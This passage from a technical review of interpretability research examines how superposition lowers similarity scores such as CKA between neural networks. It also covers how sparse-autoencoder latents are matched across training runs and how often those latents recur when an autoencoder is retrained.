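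For example, two networks can each represent the same three features with two neurons. In the first network the neurons' activations are f₁ − f₃ and f₂, and in the second they are f₁ − f₂ and f₃. Both Gram matrices have three 1s on the diagonal and two entries of −1, but the −1s are in different places because different features share a neuron. CKA's numerator is 3 and its denominator is √5 × √5 = 5, so CKA is only 0.6.

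For larger networks, Liu and colleagues suppose that the entries of A and B are independent random numbers. Take them to be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The top of the fraction is ‖BAᵀ‖². BAᵀ has m² entries, each of which is a sum of n random products with an expected square of n, so the total is about m²n. At the bottom, AAᵀ has m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, also with an expected square of n. Its m diagonal entries are sums of n squares, and their expected square is n² + 2n. Adding these up gives mn(m + n + 1), and so

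CKA ≈ m²n / mn(m + n + 1) = m / (m + n + 1)

When the number of features (n) is much larger than the number of neurons (m), the CKA is close to m/n. Two networks with 100 neurons each and the same 1,000 features would get a CKA of 100/1,101, or about 0.09.

The formula matches the one Murphy and colleagues quote for unrelated layers, except that it uses the number of features instead of the number of inputs. Debiased CKA corrects the score of unrelated layers, but it can't correct for the mixing, which lowers the score even with unlimited data.

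In simulations with 1,000 features, CKA, RSA and linear regression all gave steadily lower scores as the number of neurons fell, although the two simulated networks always represented the same features. The scores closely followed Liu and colleagues' predictions.

### Pairs that share fewer features can score higher

A score that is always too low could still rank pairs of networks correctly, but CKA doesn't always do that either. Suppose that each network represents 1,000 features and that only some of these are common to both. Only the shared features contribute to the top of the fraction, so the calculation above gives the shared proportion times m/(m + 1,001):

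| Neurons in each network | Features shared, out of 1,000 | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 500 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.23 |

The larger networks with half their features in common score higher than the smaller networks that share everything. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where they kept one network's size fixed and shrank the other to as little as a third of it, at every level of sparsity they tried. When the networks' sizes stayed the same, CKA rose with the number of shared features. But nobody knows how many features a real layer represents, so researchers can't easily tell whether two pairs of layers are equally compressed.

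Larger models are often found to resemble each other more. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because larger models have more room for their features and therefore distort them less. The same could be true of the wide networks that Morcos and colleagues found to be more alike than narrow ones.

### Why the features may still be recoverable

When a layer has fewer neurons than features, many lists f would produce the same activations. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which only one of these lists is sparse. The main condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the distance between the activations for any two sparse lists to be close to the distance between the lists, so that different sparse combinations of features produce different activations.

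Random mixing matrices very probably meet this condition if the number of neurons is at least some multiple of

k ln(n/k)

where k is the largest number of features active at once. For 1,000 features with at most 10 active, this comes to 10 × ln(100), or about 46. The exact multiple is unknown, but 100 neurons could well be enough. The two networks with a CKA of 0.09 might therefore both contain everything needed to recover their 1,000 features. An exact method would recover the same f from h_A and from h_B, and Longon and colleagues show that matching the recovered features would then give a perfect score.

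Recovery fails if too many features are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, which add up to zero. When all three features are equally active, the activations are the same as when none is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

The guarantee also assumes that the mixing matrix is known, but an SAE has to learn the directions from the activations. Shi and colleagues stress that this is a separate problem, because an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with the wrong directions. An SAE's encoder also estimates the feature strengths in a single step, whereas the methods covered by the guarantee solve an optimisation problem for each input.

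In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on artificial 100-dimensional activations, which they made from 3,200 features they chose, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the features, but three other kinds of SAE found almost none.

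The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs only 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. So although compressed sensing shows that features can survive mixing, an SAE may still miss most of them.

### Replacing neurons with latents

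Longon and colleagues tested whether SAEs raise matching scores. They first trained pairs of tiny networks, differing only in their random seed, to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active on about 10% of inputs. The two networks in each pair had weights that mixed their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5.

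They then trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network and computed the soft matching score between latents instead of neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, and the score approached 1. The score fell for the networks with 8 neurons, which had few features in common.

Latents might match across networks better than neurons do only because there are more of them and most are inactive. To control for this, the researchers compared one network's trained latents with latents from an SAE with random weights on the other network. They also knew the toy networks' true features, so they could check the latents more directly. In networks of all three sizes, the trained latents resembled these features more closely than the neurons did.

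The results were less uniform for two kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Across seeds, latents matched better than neurons in a deep layer of both networks and in a middle layer of the transformer, but worse in the middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that the features in that layer are simpler and already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefit. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that neurons match worst in deeper layers. But the explanation remains a guess, because nobody knows the true features of these networks.

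Linear regression can remix features freely, so only the network used to make the predictions should need an SAE. As expected, one network's latents generally predicted another network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Predicting latents from latents usually worked worse, which the researchers attribute to the combined errors of two SAEs. They also predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs. For the person they report in most detail, using latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, and the patterns were similar for three other people.

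Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. They found higher regression scores with latents than with neurons for most pairs, but they don't report an average gain. There are exactly 630 ways to pair 36 layers, so many of these comparisons were probably between two layers of the same model.

They also trained the two SAEs in each pair jointly. The latents of each layer had to reconstruct the other layer's activations as well as their own, which pushes the two SAEs to use the same latents for the same images. They measured the scores on 10,000 images left out of the training, so memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. Even so, the method itself produces some of it. Hahn and colleagues' correction for differences between species has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the species share some cell types.

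For language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) reports significant similarities between the latents of different models. This supports the idea that the models share features, but it doesn't show how much using latents instead of neurons improves the comparison. Longon and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### When the assumptions fail

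The estimate of m/n assumes that two networks arrange their feature directions independently, which is probably too pessimistic. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from different seeds and compared the angles between their feature directions, which is close to comparing their Gram matrices. With uncorrelated features, the angles varied widely from seed to seed. When they arranged the features in a circle and made neighbours likely to be active together, the angles were nearly the same in every network.

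They found similar agreement in vision transformers trained on photographs. The angles between the directions for different classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. These directions are unusually easy to match, because the labels determine what each one represents. Still, the result shows that data can push networks towards similar mixing. The rotation test by Khosla and Williams also showed that the mixing isn't completely arbitrary at the level of neurons.

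Because real features are correlated, the deflation can be milder. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the networks had few neurons, or when training penalized large weights, related words ended up with similar directions. "December", for example, helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Two networks trained on the same text may therefore develop similar Gram matrices.

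Correlations can also make CKA too high, because FᵀF no longer cancels out and groups of features that often occur together get more weight. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a few enormous activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. Agreement on that direction alone would bring the CKA of two such layers close to 1. SAEs also build this direction differently in each training run, because there is no unique way to build it from a few latents.

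The formulas also assume that each feature has one direction and that activations are a sum of these directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. An SAE would need several latents to cover such a feature, and two SAEs could divide it differently among their latents.

If features are not sparse enough to recover, mixing them has destroyed information. Liu and colleagues argue that a lower score is then correct, because a network that can't separate two features differs from one that can.

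### Are latents better units to match?

Latents are a better starting point than neurons for comparing networks when superposition is strong. The features a neuron carries can change with the random seed, even when the network represents the same features. Few matching neurons or a low CKA therefore don't prove that two networks have learned different features.

Treating an SAE's latents as the network's features is a further assumption. If latents from two separately trained SAEs are active on the same inputs, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may construct a new representation instead of separating features that were already there. Two SAEs might then agree because they received activations from the same images, not because the networks use the same features. Repeating the comparison with SAEs trained on activations from untrained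 networks would help to test this.

A missing match is much harder to interpret, because the second network may lack the feature or its SAE may have failed to find it, as happened with most of the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' test. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs shared only 30% of their latents when trained with different seeds on the same layer of the same language model. The network's features were identical in both cases, so the mismatches must have come from the SAEs.

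## How is one autoencoder feature matched to another?

To match latents, a researcher must choose what to compare, such as the latents' directions or the inputs on which they are active, and how to select matches once every possible pair has a similarity score. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give exact definitions for both choices and work out how they are related.

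### Directions, activations and effects

On each input, latent j has a strength z_j and adds z_j d_j to the reconstruction, where d_j is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. If two SAEs read the same layer of the same model, their directions lie in the same space and researchers can compare them directly. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product:

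decoder similarity = d_j · d_k

This needs only the SAEs' weights. Activation similarity also needs data, because it measures whether two latents are active on the same inputs:

activation similarity = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] · E[z_k²])

If two latents are each active on 100 tokens, always at the same strength, and share 50 of those tokens, their activation similarity is 0.5. Unlike the correlation between neurons, this measure does not subtract the means, and it cannot be negative because latent activations are never negative.

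Causal similarity compares what the latents do to the model's output. Researchers subtract one latent's contribution from the layer's activations h, run the remaining layers, written F, and record the change:

e_j = F(h − z_j d_j) − F(h)

causal similarity = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² · E‖e_k‖²)

The result is 1 if removing either latent changes the output in the same way, and −1 if the changes are opposite.

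Written explanations offer a fourth and weaker criterion. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents between layers of Google's Gemma 2 and had a language model label the descriptions of each pair as SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT. It labelled almost no pairs in the early layers SAME, even though the matching still had some success there at predicting which latents would be active. Inaccurate descriptions may be the reason, and a disagreement between inaccurate descriptions reveals little about the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* gives an example in which one latent's description is about abbreviated place names in legal citations and its partner's is just "Punctuation marks". The second description scored 0.49 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts when the latent is active. Guessing would score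 about the same, because the test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

### How far the criteria can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose all of a layer's activations lie along one direction g, with a strength z that varies between inputs. Two latents could both use direction g, with one active when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together. The opposite can happen if the activations are z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. If one latent adds zg₁ and another adds zg₂, they are always active together, but their decoder similarity is 0.

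Trained SAEs are unlikely to contain such pure cases. A plain ReLU latent whose strength grows with z would not switch off once z passed 2. In the other example, a sparsity penalty would usually favour a single latent along the diagonal. The proof shows that neither measure guarantees anything about the other, but it does not show how often they disagree in practice.

For causal similarity, Suvorikova and colleagues derive a simple product:

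causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. The formula is exact if the remaining layers are linear, and a good approximation if the latents' contributions are small and J hardly varies between inputs. Under these conditions, two latents that are rarely active together can't have a high causal similarity, even if their directions are similar.

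The second factor compares the directions after the remaining layers have acted on them, which can greatly change the angle between them. For example, if u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a decoder similarity of 0.98. But if the later layers respond only to v, removing one latent has the opposite effect to removing the other.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured such effects in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired latents from separately trained SAEs by decoder similarity, removed a latent and then, separately, its partner, and compared the resulting changes δ and δ′ in the model's output:

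output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. This test is stricter than causal similarity because it also depends on the size of the effect. If a partner's effect has the right direction but half the size, its causal similarity is 1, but it barely passes this test. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the partners. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

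Li also calculated the same error at the layer itself, before the rest of the model has run:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ the activation similarity and r the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and the strengths are equal, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, so the pair fails even though both similarities are fairly high. In each setting, this calculation wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. One persistent exception had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451. Researchers could therefore skip the full test for most pairs, at least in these two models.

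The choice of criterion may matter less for averages over whole dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents in the image model CLIP by decoder similarity and again by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. The training methods ranked in the same order under both criteria on three measures of consistency, but individual latents could still have been matched to different partners.

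### Choosing the partners

Suppose that SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these decoder similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Nearest-partner matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three similarities are above 0.7, so all of A's latents appear to have a counterpart. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the one with the highest total similarity matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 2.25). In this pairing, A2's similarity is only 0.40, so only two of the three latents have a good match. Nearest-partner matching also depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from B, B2's nearest partner is A2, at 0.40, so only two of B's latents have a counterpart in A.

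For real dictionaries, researchers find the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, which avoids trying every possibility. The result often agrees with nearest-partner matching. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that most latents had the same similarity to their partner under both rules. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, chose the nearest partner because it takes much less computation. When they checked with the Hungarian algorithm, the set of matched latents was almost identical, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both papers compared SAEs of equal size, which suits one-to-one matching.

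Optimal transport lets a latent divide its weight among several partners, as soft matching does for neurons. Soft matching gives every unit in a layer the same weight, but Suvorikova and colleagues set a latent's weight to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is E[z²]. A transport plan P then assigns weight from the latents of one SAE to those of the other, so that every latent in both dictionaries gives or receives exactly its own weight. The best plan minimizes

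total cost = Σⱼₖ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − sⱼₖ)

where sⱼₖ is the chosen similarity. In the example, let A1, A2 and A3 have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and let B1, B2 and B3 have 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A3 then sends all its weight to B3, and A1 sends all of its weight to B1. That leaves room for only 0.2 of A2's weight at B1, so the other 0.1 goes to B2. A2 is two-thirds B1 and one-third B2. The total cost is 0.31, and A2 accounts for 0.20 of it, which identifies the latent most responsible for the difference between the dictionaries.

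Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty that spreads the weight slightly more evenly, which makes the plan unique and quick to compute. The size of the penalty affects the result, so researchers have to report it too.

The experiments used activation similarity. Two SAEs trained on a tiny language model of children's stories each had a latent for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this was only 54.76% of the weight the other received. The second latent therefore matches the first almost completely but also covers something else. Matching also depends on the texts used, as the average cost of matching the same SAEs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. Decoder similarity, which uses no texts, could not have detected this difference.

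### Splitting and absorption

Two SAEs can also represent the same information with different numbers of latents. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in one SAE replace a single latent in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, this latent split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

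Suppose that letters account for 50% of the original latent's energy, digits for 30% and encoded text for 20%, and that the three new latents are never active together. In the simplified model of Suvorikova and colleagues, each new latent's activation similarity to the original is the square root of its share, giving 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. One-to-one matching pairs the original latent with the one for letters, so the other two appear to be new. Transport divides the original latent's weight 50:30:20, which correctly describes the split.

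Feature absorption can happen when one feature implies another. The word "lion" starts with L, so an SAE might have one latent for words starting with L and one for "lion", with both active on "lion". In another SAE, the "lion" latent may also encode the first letter, and the L latent then stays silent on that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this can reduce the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. If the two directions are at right angles and each latent has a strength of 1, the strengths add up to 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41.

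The new "lion" latent has a decoder similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to both of the old latents. If 5% of the old L latent's energy fell on "lion", transport sends 5% of that latent's weight to the new "lion" latent and 95% to the new L latent. All of the old "lion" latent's weight goes to the new one. The new "lion" latent therefore receives weight from both old latents, whereas after a split each new latent receives weight from only one. In a full dictionary the pattern would be less clean, because thousands of other latents could receive some of the same weight.

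Larger SAEs can also combine latents. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one could use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one latent instead of two. The "blue square" latent then has no single match in the small SAE, and the small SAE's "blue" latent matches parts of three latents in the larger one. To compare SAEs of different sizes, Leask and colleagues therefore linked all latents whose decoder similarity was above a threshold and swapped whole connected groups.

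Biologists face a similar problem when they compare distant species. The lamprey has only about half as many types of bipolar cell as the mouse, so if every mouse type has a lamprey counterpart, some lamprey type must correspond to more than one mouse type. Forcing a one-to-one match would wrongly make the remaining mouse types look new. But when one ancestral cell type gives rise to several, the animals themselves have changed, whereas a latent can split even when the network is exactly the same and only the SAE's description of it has changed.

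Splitting does not seem to explain most of the failed matches in Li's experiment, which compared SAEs of the same size. Li replaced the single partner with a group of up to eight latents, and then with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In the middle layer of DINOv2, single partners produced 304 passes out of 2,560, groups also produced 304, and weighted sums produced 345. If the unmatched latents had just been split into a few pieces, these replacements should have recovered many more of them.

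### Matching by meaning in a shared space

Decoder similarity works poorly between distant layers of a model, because the layers represent information differently. Balagansky and colleagues matched features across layers by finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest squared differences between the SAEs' weights. They first rescaled the weights because activations grow from layer to layer. The rescaling improved the matches, and neighbouring later layers matched well. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* notes that all the SAEs in the collection they used had started from the same random seed, which probably helped.

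Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, replaced the direction with a record of the contexts in which a latent is active. For each latent, they took the tokens on which it was most active and weighted them by its strength. They then represented every token by the model's activations at one reference layer, so that a latent from any layer became a weighted cloud of points in the same space. The distance between two latents is the lowest cost of moving one cloud onto the other:

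distance(i, j) = minimum over π of Σ_pq π_pq · cost(x_p, x_q)

Here x_p and x_q are the points for two tokens, and π_pq is the weight moved between them. The transport is therefore between tokens, not latents, and each latent is matched to its nearest counterpart.

This method can match latents that are never active on the same token. If one latent responds to "Paris" in some texts and another to "Rome" in others, their activation similarity is 0, but their clouds may lie close together. Matching them is useful if both represent European capitals, but misleading if each represents one city. Cao and colleagues report that their method matched latents more accurately than decoder directions or a language model did, and that it distinguished between closely related latents for adding digits. The method defines meaning by how the model arranges contexts at the reference layer, so the result depends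 on which layer is chosen. Two separately trained models share no such layer, which makes matching between them harder.

### Where the threshold of 0.7 comes from

Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But at that threshold, one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

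Leask and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.7 after inserting latents from a larger SAE for GPT-2 into a smaller one. Latents with no partner above 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they carried new information. More similar latents tended to make it worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2, they used 0.4. They based both values on exploratory analysis and did not intend 0.7 as a universal threshold.

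Later papers have kept the 0.7 cutoff but applied it differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights give it the same one-to-one partner, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. The similarities it measured formed two clusters, one high and one low, which gives some justification for a cutoff. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses only decoder directions and lets several latents have the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents that match under a loose rule and under a strict one, as well as the average similarity, which needs no cutoff.

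Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the cutoff can matter. They compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, so the figures do not measure the effect of the seed alone. These are the shares of latents that matched in the language model Qwen3-8B, for a ReLU SAE and for a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs:

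| Requirement | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder give the same partner | 82.49% | 84.69% |
| Both cosines also at least 0.3 | 61.70% | 72.78% |
| Both cosines also at least 0.5 | 41.41% | 49.49% |
| Both cosines also at least 0.7 | 29.51% | 18.24% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the BatchTopK share to a quarter and reverses the ranking of the two SAEs. But when Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for SAEs trained from different seeds on GPT-2, the share of recurring latents changed while the ranking of SAE types stayed the same.

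A cosine of 0.7 is too low for substituting one latent for another. By Li's formula, the lowest possible layer error for given values of c and ρ is 1 − (cρ)². At a decoder cosine of 0.7, this is 0.51 even if both latents are active on exactly the same inputs, about twice the limit of 0.25. To meet the limit, cρ must be at least 0.87. Li found that the cosine cutoffs that best predicted whether two latents had the same effect on the output were 0.71 for the encoder but 0.96 for the decoder.

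## How many features come back when the autoencoder is retrained?

The easiest test of recurrence is to retrain only the SAE on the same language model, so any difference between the dictionaries must come from the SAE or its training. The closest equivalent in biology is running the clustering program again on data from the same retina. If the cell types changed each time, biologists would attribute the changes to the program.

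In early work, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT2-small from different seeds and found similar latents. Leask and colleagues also found close agreement between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, with 94% of latents having a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Later studies, mostly of newer kinds of SAE, found less agreement.

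### A strict rule finds 30% to 42%

Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the block of neurons in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Under a strict matching rule, which counts a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, 42% of latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

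The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight other runs. The actual figure was about 35%, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents would probably remain unmatched even with more runs.

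Many of these unmatched latents have a clear meaning. On average, descriptions better predicted when a latent was active if it was found in more of the SAEs, but a sizeable share of the latents found in only one also scored well. One of these latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE and finds no latent for such citations therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent them.

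Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of the mismatches, partly because longer training tends to increase absorption but made their SAEs more alike.

### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 1 billion tokens of training data. They took one SAE as a reference and calculated, for each of its latents,

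p = (number of other SAEs containing a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

A latent with a match in 76 of the other SAEs has p = 0.8. The average p was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About half counted as stable (p of at least 0.95), and about a tenth counted as unstable (p of 0.05 or less).

Unstable latents mostly detect spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often detect phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone in 88 of 100 cases.

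Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much each group contributes by removing a random set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger number of unstable latents more than made up for their lower frequency. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more, with predictions measured when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Most of what the SAE captures is therefore in latents that recur.

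### Why the rates differ

The average of p is also the share of latents expected to match in a single other run, so the 75% on GPT-2 can be compared with the 42% on Pythia-160M. Much of the gap could come from the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match. The main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also used a different model and a dictionary half the size.

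Gerasimov and colleagues' results for other models help to separate these causes. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 56.9% of the 32,768 latents were stable. Each of these matched in at least 95% of the other runs, so the average match rate across all latents was at least 0.569 × 0.95, or 54%. That is well above 42%, even though the model and the number of latents are the same. The looser rule probably explains part of the difference, but the two teams also used different training text and different activations from the model.

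Dictionary size had no uniform effect. These are the shares of unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. That holds here for Pythia, but not for the early layer of GPT-2. The researchers don't explain the jump to 46.8%.

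The number of features that come back also depends on the type of SAE, as this comparison on layer 7 of GPT-2 shows. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
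| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Almost no ReLU latents were unstable, which helps explain the 94% in Leask and colleagues' ReLU SAEs. But in this comparison, more stable dictionaries generally explained less of the variance in the activations, and the ReLU SAE explained the least.

### More data helps up to a point

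Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
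| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means only that matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same counterpart. At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents already had such a partner, but the average decoder cosine of matched latents was just 0.454. Such partners can have quite different descriptions. For example, one ReLU latent for medical words was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

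Good reconstruction needed much less data. Even SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. Researchers who check only reconstruction could therefore stop training long before the latents are reproducible.

The match rates may also be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three examples of matched latents that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

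When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### Unstable latents occupy a region that recurs

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something real. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues examined the space that all the unstable latents span together. They measured how many dimensions a group of decoder directions uses with its effective rank:

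effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one makes up 90% of the total and the other 10%, it is only about 1.4. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for stable ones.

The unstable latents occupied a similar region from run to run. The main directions of that region in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as for those of the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one dictionary worked about equally well in another. But the region's effective rank is high, at 450 out of 768. Any two subspaces with that many dimensions must overlap, so a recurring region is much less specific than a recurring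 latent.

The researchers then built an artificial case to show how this could happen. They generated activations of 32 numbers, each combining 8 of 100 features. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself recurred more reliably than chance would predict. With 20 features in two dimensions, different sets of latents can describe the plane about equally well, and the seed affects which set the SAE learns.

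Gerasimov and colleagues say this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but that they haven't shown it produces all of them in real models. Where it applies, a researcher should match the whole region, because its individual latents are partly arbitrary.

### Wider dictionaries add latents and combine old ones

There may also be no correct dictionary size. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete (none are missing) and atomic (none can be divided into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight ReLU SAEs for GPT2-small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

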